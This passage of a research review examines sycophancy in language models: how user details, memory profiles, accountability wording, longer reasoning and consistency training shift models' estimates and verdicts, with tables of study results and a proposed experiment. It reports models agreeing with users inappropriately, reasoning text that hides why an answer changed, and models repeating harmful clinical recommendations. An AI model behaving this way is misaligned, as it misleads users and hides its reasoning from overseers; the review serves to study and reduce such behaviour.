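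Some prompts included the student's own conversations, and some included a short memory profile based on them. As a control, others included unrelated conversations of the same length, which ChatGPT wrote about facts and writing tasks. The table shows by how many percentage points each addition raised the share of sycophantic answers.

| Model | Sycophantic answers with nothing added | Unrelated conversations | Student's conversations | Memory profile |
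|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | not significant |

The unrelated conversations revealed nothing about the student, but they had three quarters of the effect of the student's own conversations on Gemini and at least as much effect on GPT-4.1 Mini. Most of what looks like a reaction to the user in these two models would therefore have happened with any long text. Llama 4 Scout had trouble with long texts in general. The researchers had to exclude 55% of the unrelated conversations because the model produced gibberish after them.

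Memory profiles had a much larger effect in some models, including a 33-point rise in Claude Sonnet 4. But the prompt that supplied the profile also told the model to personalize its answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the facts about the user. In GPT-5.1, neither the profile nor the student's conversations made a significant difference.

If models used these details to work out what a student wanted to hear, models that understood a student better should have agreed with the student more. The researchers tested this in two models by asking each to describe the student's personality and having the student rate the description. Better understanding was not associated with more agreement.

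For politics, though, students rated a model's explanations of policy as closer to their own views when the model understood those views more accurately. The effect was modest. Each one-point increase in understanding went with a rise of 0.20 points on a four-point scale for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.12 for GPT-4.1 Mini. This is better evidence that models infer a user's views and write to fit them, although the prompt asked for an explanation of any one policy, so much of the fit could come from harmless choices about which policy to explain.

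Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran the cleanest comparison between relevant and irrelevant facts about a user. They wrote 3,298 messages for invented people, each containing a claim designed to get a model to agree when it shouldn't. Fourteen models answered each message with no profile, after a one-paragraph profile of the person it was written for, and after someone else's profile.

The matching profile raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points in Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. The profile of somebody else, which is the closest thing in these four studies to a set of useless facts about the user, made little difference.

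The effect of the matching profile shrank to 3.87 points when a long conversation about science, mathematics and coding separated it from the message. That conversation alone reduced inappropriate agreement by 1.45 points. This conflicts with the increases that Jain and colleagues found after unrelated conversations, but the two studies used different models, texts and questions, any of which could explain the difference.

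Every message contained a claim for the model to agree or disagree with, so the experiment shows that details about a user can increase ordinary sycophancy. It doesn't test whether those details can change a judgment when the user has made no claim.

### Rival explanations

Three other explanations could account for many of these results, and each one contradicts a different part of the argument for sycophancy.

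The simplest explanation is that the model is distractible and reacts to useless text wherever it comes from. In that case, the user is not the cause and the third premise is false. The effect of unrelated conversations on Gemini and Llama supports this explanation, but the small effect of mismatched profiles counts against it, at least for short additions.

Demographic bias is a reaction to a group the user appears to belong to. For example, a model might take a woman's chest pain less seriously than a man's. Its judgment then depends on who is asking, but it doesn't shift towards what she wants. This bias is sycophancy only in the broad sense, and a company that classified it as sycophancy might overlook the discrimination.

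Bias and sycophancy can also occur together. Fu and colleagues describe a model that infers what the user thinks from a stereotype about a group, then shifts towards that view. Only the shift is sycophantic. Kimi's reaction to the conservative with a left-leaning opinion looks like stereotyping without that shift.

The third explanation is legitimate tailoring, where the detail does affect the best answer. For example, a user who has mentioned a bad knee should get a different exercise plan. The detail is relevant in such cases, so the second premise is false. Jain and colleagues argue that advice should acknowledge how users see themselves while still offering constructive guidance, so a model can use what it knows about users without agreeing with them.

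Tailoring is hardest to separate from sycophancy when there is no single right answer, as when a model comments on a news story. The two are easier to separate when the answer is a probability. A model can explain a student's chances more gently to an anxious parent than to a statistician, but it should give both the same number.

A source swap, which keeps the detail fixed and changes only who supplies it, can help separate the explanations. When the detail is about a person, the experimenter also needs to change whom it describes. For example, one version of a prompt could have a lonely user ask about a dispute they were involved in, and another could have a user ask about a dispute between strangers, one of whom is lonely.

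| Explanation | Detail describes the user | Same detail describes a stranger in the same position | What else to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distractibility | Judgment shifts | Similar shift | Dull, unrelated facts have a similar effect |
| Demographic bias | Judgment shifts | Similar shift | The shift follows the stereotype, even against the user's interests |
| Legitimate tailoring | Advice or wording changes | Advice to the stranger changes in the same way | Facts and probabilities change only if the detail bears on them |
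| Sycophancy | Judgment shifts towards what the user wants | Little or no shift | The shift reverses when the user wants the opposite |

The last column is needed because a larger shift for the user doesn't establish sycophancy by itself. A model might just give more weight to facts about the person it is talking to. Reversing what the user wants, while keeping everything else the same, tests whether the model's answer changes to match.

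None of the four studies includes all the comparisons. Li, Menon and colleagues changed whose conduct the model was judging but did not give the narrator a mood. Bhattacharjee and colleagues changed whose profile the model saw but always presented it as the user's. Combining the two designs would be fairly easy.

### Three hard examples

In the first example, adding a useless fact about tennis to the case lowers the estimate from 0.75 to 0.65. If the estimate falls just as far when that fact comes from a school record, this isn't sycophancy under any of the definitions.

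Suppose instead that the estimate stays at 0.75 with the school record and falls only when the user mentions the tennis. The broad definition now applies, but the narrow one still doesn't, because the user has shown no wish for a lower number. The experimenter can test whether the model is deferring to the user's assumption that tennis matters by having the user say instead, "I've copied out everything on her form, and I don't know what's useful." If the estimate no longer falls, the model was probably deferring to that assumption; otherwise, it was probably reacting to the user for some other reason.

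Suppose the user mentions being a vegetarian, which is irrelevant to the question, and the model's estimate for a student falls from 0.75 to 0.70. Vegetarians have no obvious stake in how a student does, so the lower estimate wouldn't please the user, and distraction or a strange bias is a more likely cause than sycophancy. But if the same user asks whether a school should stop serving meat, their vegetarianism suggests which answer they would welcome. A shift toward that answer could be sycophancy even though the user hasn't given an opinion.

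The same fact can therefore distract a model in one conversation and cause sycophancy in another. Fu and colleagues paired political identities with political questions, where the models could guess what users might want to hear. They did not test whether a model answers a question about a student's grades differently when the user is conservative, so their experiment provides little evidence about how models react to irrelevant details such as tennis.

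The hardest example is a detail that seems irrelevant but reveals what the user hopes to hear. The user says, "I've already booked a restaurant to celebrate," and the model raises its estimate from 0.75 to 0.82. If the user knows nothing about the student beyond her study hours, the booking is no evidence of how she will do, but it shows that the user hopes she will do well.

This would be sycophancy under every definition here except the one that requires agreement with a stated opinion. The two-student comparison also distinguishes it from dilution, because a sycophantic shift of the same size would raise both estimates, the idle student's from 0.25 to 0.34. The experimenter can then reverse what the user hopes for. If the user needs one more struggling student to fill a summer course they run, a sycophantic model should lower both estimates.

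The closest evidence comes from *SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026), which gave nine open models the same social situations in eight versions. One version was neutral. Most of the others added a short line in which the user sounded confident, unsure or distressed, asked for reassurance, said that others agreed, or raised the opposite view. Models were often more likely to side with the user when the user asked for reassurance or expressed distress, and tended to be less likely to when the user raised the opposite view. These shifts follow what the user seems to want, as the narrow definition of sycophancy requires.

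Huang and colleagues also measure a model's instability as the fraction of version pairs in which its verdicts differ. If a model sides with the user in two of the eight versions, its verdicts differ in 12 of the 28 pairs, which gives a score of 0.43. A model that always or never sides with the user scores 0, so stability alone can't show whether a model is sycophantic.

In these versions, the user's wish for reassurance was fairly explicit. With a restaurant booking, the model has to infer the user's hope from a fact. The experiments with moods and political groups suggest that models can make such inferences, but a test with hopes implied by ordinary details would be more direct. The test should also ask for a probability, because a model that congratulates the user on the restaurant but keeps its estimate at 0.75 is friendly but not sycophantic.

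### Whether it has been overlooked

If reactions to irrelevant details count as sycophancy, those involving details about the user are no longer an overlooked form of it. Researchers have now tested political identity, moods, conversation histories, memory profiles and requests for reassurance. It was fair to call these reactions overlooked a few years ago, when the usual tests relied on stated opinions and objections such as "Are you sure?" and rarely told the model anything else about the user. Kimi's results show what such tests can miss.

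Researchers have for years studied useless facts about a case as distractions rather than as sycophancy, in arithmetic, medicine and law. This is reasonable, since most of those effects don't seem to need a user. But researchers have neglected to test this by comparing facts that come from users with facts that come from third parties. BASIL makes that comparison, but for opinions. No published study appears to make it for an irrelevant detail like tennis while also measuring whether the estimate moves towards the middle.

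That gap shows that researchers have overlooked a test, but not necessarily a form of sycophancy, because the test might find that models dilute just as much when a school record mentions the tennis as when the user does. The evidence for sycophancy is strongest where a detail reveals what the user thinks or hopes, which is irrelevant to the question but relevant to pleasing the user.

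## Accountability prompts, longer reasoning and training as remedies for models

The human evidence gives no reason to expect that adding "You will have to justify your estimate to a panel of experts" to a prompt will stop a model from diluting its estimates. In Tetlock and Boettger's study, useless details weakened predictions about twice as much among accountable participants as among others. But the accountable participants expected a real interview, while a model usually faces none and may keep no memory of its answer after the conversation ends. The added line can affect the estimate only as text that the model reads before it answers.

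### What an accountability prompt could do

The line about the panel could make the model dilute more, as accountability did for people. People who expect to defend a judgment write differently from people who don't, and a model trained on their text may reproduce the difference when it reads the line. If a model lowers the student's chances from 0.75 to 0.65 after reading about her tennis, its log odds fall by 44%, much like those of the anonymous participants in the grade task. If the line raised that loss to the accountable participants' 82%, the model would answer 0.55. Its estimate from the study hours alone should stay near 0.75, because accountability didn't make people more moderate when they had only useful facts.

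The model might instead treat the line as a sign that it is being graded. Developers train models partly by scoring their answers, so a mention of evaluation could bring out the kind of answer that used to earn high scores. This could reduce or increase dilution, depending on how those answers were scored. Graders who compared estimates with a known answer would have rewarded the model for ignoring the tennis, but those who liked thorough answers would have rewarded it for using every detail. If the grading explanation is right, "An automated system will score your estimate" should have about the same effect as the line about the panel, even though nobody has to give an automated system reasons.

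The line might instead get the model to reason more. A justification needs reasons, and a model that writes them down before it answers can use them. If so, a plain request to think for longer should have the same effect, and the effect should vanish when the model has to answer at once. A model produces its text in sequence, so an explanation that comes after the number can't change the number. "Give your estimate and then justify it" therefore adds no reasoning to the estimate unless the model also reasons beforehand.

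### Prompts that mention evaluation or responsibility

Seo and colleagues tested some wordings of this kind in their study of claim framing. They gave 14 open-weight models about 42,000 factual questions and stated a correct or incorrect opinion in 21 ways. The 21 wordings fell into eight groups, and the researchers compared the models' accuracy between wordings in the same group.

| What varied | Wordings compared | Largest difference in accuracy |
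|---|---|---|
| Who judges whom | "I will be evaluating your response." / "I always trust AI expertise." | 0.02 |
| Social pressure | "Do not let me down with a wrong answer." / "You don't necessarily have to be accurate." | 0.02 |
| Stakes | "Your response will be used for a very important project." / "I'm just curious about it." | 0.04 |

The models in this study did not react much to these mentions of evaluation, but reacted far more to other changes of wording. When the user wrote "We think the answer is X" and asked what "we" think, an incorrect opinion lowered average accuracy by 0.29, to 0.28.

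The study tests opinions, though, rather than irrelevant facts. Every prompt in the table also included "I think the answer is X", which revealed the user's view. In people, knowing the other person's view encourages conformity rather than dilution. Measuring only accuracy can also miss dilution.

The 0.02 difference is evidence against a grading cue having a strong effect on short factual answers, but for two further reasons it does not prove that accountability prompts do nothing. It compares two wordings, so it would miss an effect they share. The models also had to answer in a word or phrase without reasoning, which rules out one of the main ways an accountability prompt could work.

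In *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) varied how health prompts assigned responsibility. They wrote 4,320 prompts in English and Chinese from 60 low-risk questions, such as one about the age limits for a vaccine. Some prompts cited an institution ("According to ADA guidelines..."), some took responsibility off the model ("I know you are not a doctor, but..."), and the rest did neither. A separate model scored five models' answers from 1 to 5 for how much important content they left out, with 5 the worst.

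In English, citing an institution raised the score by 0.116, and removing responsibility from the model raised it by 0.056. In Chinese, citing an institution lowered the score by 0.027, and removing responsibility had no significant effect. If models put more effort into answers they were responsible for, removing that responsibility should have made their answers worse in both languages. The small English effect is weak support for this idea, particularly since citing an institution had a larger effect without removing responsibility from the model.

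Xu and colleagues use the term "differential information dilution" for when some users get less informative answers than others. For example, a model might list three warning signs for one patient and only one for another. Their result concerns omitted information, whereas the dilution effect occurs when a useless fact weakens a judgment, so it has no direct bearing on that effect.

### Longer reasoning

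Tetlock and Boettger attributed the extra dilution among accountable people to more elaborate thinking. The nearest counterpart is the reasoning text that many current models write before they answer, which developers can make longer or shorter.

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which longer reasoning makes answers worse. In one task, they gave nine models facts about each of 500 students from a public dataset, including hours of study, hours of sleep and level of stress, and asked them to predict the student's grade on a scale from 0 to 10. Study hours were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with actual grades. Several of the other facts had little or no connection with grades.

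When the researchers asked for longer reasoning, Claude Opus 4's predictions followed study hours less closely and sleep and stress more closely. Its errors grew, as did those of Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini. But Qwen3-32B became more accurate, and several other models showed no clear trend. When the prompt left the length of reasoning to the models, most results were flat or noisy.

The result for Opus 4 closely resembles that of the accountable students, who let details such as tennis and cheerfulness affect their predictions. But the correlation between study hours and predicted grades can weaken for two reasons. Each extra hour of study may raise the predicted grade by less than before, which would be dilution, or it may raise the grade by just as much while sleep and stress add variation. Every prompt also contained all the facts, so there is no estimate from study hours alone for comparison.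 Adding a prompt with only study hours would make the task a proper dilution experiment with little extra work.

Errors fell for every model when the prompt included 8 or 16 other students with their actual grades, and Opus 4's predictions kept following study hours at every reasoning length. A school that makes hundreds of predictions could supply such examples, but few people asking about one student could.

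Gema and colleagues also tried a much simpler task. They told the model that it had an apple and an orange, added up to five irrelevant probability puzzles, and asked how many fruits it had. Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with longer reasoning. DeepSeek R1's accuracy with five puzzles dropped from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest. In their reasoning texts, the models repeatedly returned to the puzzles and tried to use everything in the prompt.

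*Lost in the Noise* found a similar pattern by sampling five answers to each question and sorting them by length. Without distractors, longer answers did better on two benchmarks and worse on two others, but with distractors they did worse on all four. This doesn't show that length caused the errors, because a model that has already made a mistake may write more as a result. The experiments in which Gema and colleagues asked for longer reasoning are better evidence about cause.

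In Watanabe and colleagues' medical cases, by contrast, more reasoning greatly reduced newer models' reactions to irrelevant sentences in most comparisons. One possible reason is that each case came with a scoring system that fixes which facts count. A model can check the mother's osteoarthritis against the scoring system and discard it, whereas the grade task includes no rule for deciding whether sleep counts. This explanation fits the fruit task badly, because the puzzles there obviously don't matter. The models tested on that task date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones might do better.

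### What reasoning does to a user's opinion

The evidence that reasoning helps is stronger for ordinary sycophancy. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave six models questions along with a wrong answer suggested by either the user or "a Stanford professor". The models either answered directly or reasoned first. The table shows how often a model switched from a correct answer to the suggested one.

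| Model | User's suggestion, direct answer | User's suggestion, reasoning first | Professor's suggestion, direct answer | Professor's suggestion, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.3% | 8.2% | 83.9% | 20.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5% | 25.1% | 50.7% | 18.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% | 23.9% | 77.3% | 44.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.9% | 14.5% | 50.4% | 23.3% |
| o3-mini | 5.5% | 1.3% | 21.8% | 11.6% |
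| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% | 17.2% | 16.0% | 25.1% |

Reasoning reduced sycophancy in five of the six models, often by a lot, but roughly doubled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of giving in to the user. All six models are old by late-2026 standards.

Reasoning can also hide the problem. When a model gave the suggested answer after reasoning, the text often supported a different option, or none, and then switched to the suggested one at the end. In other cases it contained a false calculation or an invented fact. On questions with no right answer, the models tended to list the advantages of the suggested option and leave out its drawbacks. Even when reasoning led a model away from the suggestion, the text usually didn't mention the suggestion.

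Asking a model to justify its answer may therefore not make its errors visible. A model could lower its estimate of the student's chances because of her tennis, then write two sensible paragraphs about how long hours don't guarantee good grades. A teacher who read them couldn't tell that the estimate was 0.75 before the tennis was mentioned. Comparing the model's answers with and without the detail is a much better check than reading its explanation.

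Feng and colleagues also examined the internals of the three open-weight models they tested, to estimate which answer each one favored at a given point. Before the models had written anything, an instruction to reason already made them favor the suggested answer less. So a request for reasons can work partly as a cue, apart from the reasoning that follows. An experiment that only compares "explain your reasoning" with "answer directly" can't separate the effect of the cue from the effect of the reasoning.

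More reasoning may also make a model reject correct arguments along with wrong ones. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026), simulated doctors argued with models about diagnoses in 61 published cases. Without reasoning, GPT-5 kept a correct diagnosis against a plausible wrong argument 54% of the time. With reasoning, this rose to as much as 94%. But the share of wrong diagnoses that it corrected after hearing the right argument fell from 86% to about 26%, a drop that a test using only wrong arguments would have missed.

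A model like this might ignore the tennis, but it might also ignore the news that the student has missed two months of classes.

### Telling the model what is uncertain

In the same clinical study, Lopez and colleagues tested a simpler remedy. They told GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash that the doctor's input might be unreliable. In one version, the doctor's reasoning began with a statement such as "I am not confident in my reasoning". In another, the background instructions described the doctor as inexperienced. A third version did both.

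Misleading reasoning from a doctor reduced the share of GPT-5's lists of possible diagnoses that included the right one from 75.5% to 65.1%. The share fell by about 3 points in Gemini and Claude. All three versions of the warning offset the loss in GPT-5 and Gemini. In Claude, the doctor's own statement of uncertainty raised the share from 67.3% to 73.0%, slightly above the 70.5% it reached alone.

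The researchers also put the warning in front of good reasoning from an expert, and the models kept the large benefit of that reasoning. If the warning had made them discount everything, they would have lost this benefit too. The human study in which participants learned that some of their information might not be relevant lacked this comparison. However, the test has a weakness because the expert's list already contained the correct diagnosis, so a model could benefit by copying it without judging how good the reasoning was.

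The warning hardly changed how often GPT-5 and Gemini ranked the right diagnosis first after misleading reasoning. It sharply reduced how often the models repeated the doctor's mildly or moderately harmful recommendations. But even with a warning, GPT-5 repeated between 37% and 52% of the potentially fatal ones in at least one of 20 runs, compared with 41% without a warning.

All of this concerns a doctor's opinions, which may be false, whereas the student does play tennis and the uncertainty is about whether that matters. Users could easily give the equivalent warning, "I don't know whether the tennis is relevant", but a model could well respond to it differently from "I'm not sure that she plays tennis". Showing that the warning works would require checking that the study hours keep their full effect.

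Prompts of this kind also need testing on each model separately. Xu and colleagues instructed models to keep the medical content of their answers the same however a question was phrased. This prompt reduced omissions in four of the five models and slightly increased them in DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Another remedy in the clinical study was to run each case 20 times and keep only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs. This removed most of the harmful recommendations and kept 73% of the helpful ones. Repeated runs would do little to reduce dilution, because if the detail about tennis lowers every estimate from 0.75 to about 0.65, the average of 20 estimates will also be about 0.65.

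### Training for consistent answers

Developers who can retrain the model have a more direct option in consistency training, which teaches a model to answer a question the same way with and without an irrelevant cue. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) applied it to GPT-3.5 in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. They collected the model's answers to ordinary questions, added a user's suggested answer to each question, and trained the model to still give its original answer. The method needs no answer key because the model's original answers serve as the training targets.

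They then tested cues that the model had not seen in training. One was a remark about an answer option, for example that option B begins with L, the twelfth letter of the alphabet. This is closer to an irrelevant fact than anything in the studies of opinions. Before training, the remark pulled 14% of answers towards the option it mentioned, beyond what chance would produce. After training, it pulled 6%. Training the model on its own answers without any added cues reduced the figure only to 12%, so most of the improvement came from including cues in the training. However, the test measured only how far the remark pulled answers towards one option. It didn't test whether the training would stop a useless fact from moving an estimate towards the middle.

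*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) tested larger models and added a second method, which trains the model's internal activity, rather than its output, to match. With either method, Gemma 3 27B avoided the user's wrong answer about 80% of the time, up from 68%, and its accuracy on the plain questions didn't fall. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had less room to improve, rose from 86% to 89% with output training and to 87% with the internal method. The researchers warned that models might learn to ignore too much.

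A study from October 2026 suggests that they were right to worry. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, compared four versions of consistency training on two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. All four made the models less likely to follow a user's suggestions, both wrong and correct. On questions that a model got wrong without a suggestion, correct suggestions lost about as much influence as wrong ones, or slightly more.

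This is because the training target is the answer the model gives without the suggestion, whether or not that answer is right. Of the 1,213 suggestions in the training data, 239 were correct. Gemma's own answer disagreed with 144 of those, so the method trained Gemma to reject them.

The benefit also depended on where the suggestion appeared. All the training examples put it before the question. When it came at the end of the prompt, two of the methods removed less than a tenth of the models' tendency to follow wrong suggestions. Training on suggestions in several positions helped when the suggestion came at the end, but for Llama it halved the benefit when the suggestion came at the beginning. The improvement also carried over less well to five new kinds of cue, including the irrelevant remark about an answer option. The earlier result with GPT-3.5 was more encouraging, perhaps partly because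 of the variety of its training data. Chua and colleagues had used 64 paraphrases of the suggestion and found that the benefits spread much less when they used only one.

A developer could adapt the method to dilution by training a model to give the same estimate for the student whether or not the description mentions tennis. This would have two problems.

The estimate made without the irrelevant detail about tennis may be the wrong one. Sanborn and colleagues' participants overestimated the strength of useful evidence when they saw it alone. If a model does the same, consistency training would teach it to give that overestimate with or without the detail, so a developer should check for this pattern before training.

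The other problem is that a model can satisfy the training by ignoring every fact after the first. To prevent this, the data should include added facts that matter. If the second fact has a likelihood ratio of 3, as the study hours do, the target should be 0.90 rather than 0.75. BASIL's fine-tuning used Bayes' rule in a similar way for opinions, with mixed results. Gupta and colleagues also tried targets that depended on whether a suggestion was likely to be right, but these mostly weakened the training without making it more selective. They point to a more promising approach by Wang and colleagues, who rewarded models for correct answers while giving them cues that were right half the time. Those models resisted cues without losing accuracy when the cues were correct.

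It may be easier to train a model to ignore a useless fact than an opinion. An opinion can be right or wrong, and a model often can't determine which, but tennis has no bearing on grades in any of the examples where the experimenter has made it irrelevant. The model only has to learn which kinds of fact matter to which questions. It is not known whether training on hobbies and grades would carry over to medical questions about osteoarthritis and strokes.

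### Crossing evidence, accountability and source

None of these studies varies the evidence, the accountability wording and the source of a useless detail in the same experiment. Doing so could show whether accountability prompts help models, and why.

The evidence would come in the four forms that Tetlock and Boettger used, namely the study hours alone, with useless details, with further supporting evidence, and with opposing evidence. Each would appear with one of five sentences:

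- a neutral sentence of similar length
- "You will have to explain to a panel how you reached your estimate."
- "An automated system will score your estimate."
- "Think about this for as long as you can."
- "Nobody will check or record your estimate."

The last sentence corresponds to the promise of anonymity in the human experiment. The panel's opinion should stay unknown, since otherwise the model might simply agree with it. The sentence should come before the evidence in half the prompts and after it in the other half, because people respond best to accountability when they learn of it early, and position made a large difference to consistency training. The detail about tennis would come from the school record, the user or a classmate, and each version would include a statement that a computer picked it at random.

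Combining 40 useless details with two students, three sources, five sentences each tried in two positions, and reasoning turned on or off gives 4,800 prompts that contain a useless detail. The other forms of evidence need fewer prompts.

Suppose that with the neutral sentence a model estimates 0.75 from the study hours alone, 0.65 when the tennis is added, and 0.90 when the added fact is instead as useful as the study hours. The table shows how the line about the panel might change these estimates.

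| Effect of the line about the panel | Study hours only | With tennis | With a second useful fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| More dilution, as in people | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.90 or higher |
| General caution | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Ignoring whatever comes second | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| A real cure | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The tennis column alone can't distinguish more dilution from general caution, because the estimate falls in both. The share of evidence lost does differ. It is 82% with more dilution but stays at 44% with general caution, which shrinks every estimate in the same proportion. The tennis column also can't distinguish a real cure from ignoring whatever comes second, so the experiment needs the second useful fact.

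The other sentences, the sources and the reasoning settings then help to explain any change.

| Explanation | Reasoning turned off | Other sentences | Source of the tennis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue learned from human text | More dilution remains | Scoring has less effect than the panel | Little difference |
| Sign of grading | Effect remains, in either direction | Scoring has about the same effect as the panel | Little difference |
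| Request for more reasoning | Effect disappears | "Think about this" has about the same effect as the panel | Little difference |
| Deference to the user | Effect may remain | Effect grows if the user replaces the panel | Larger loss when the user supplies the tennis |

These predictions don't fully separate the explanations. An instruction can act as a cue before any reasoning starts, as it did in the three open-weight models, so "Think about this" might still have some effect with reasoning turned off. Two of the explanations could also be true at once. If the panel and the request to think both increase dilution when the model reasons, but only the panel does when it can't, the model is probably reacting to both the human cue and the extra reasoning.
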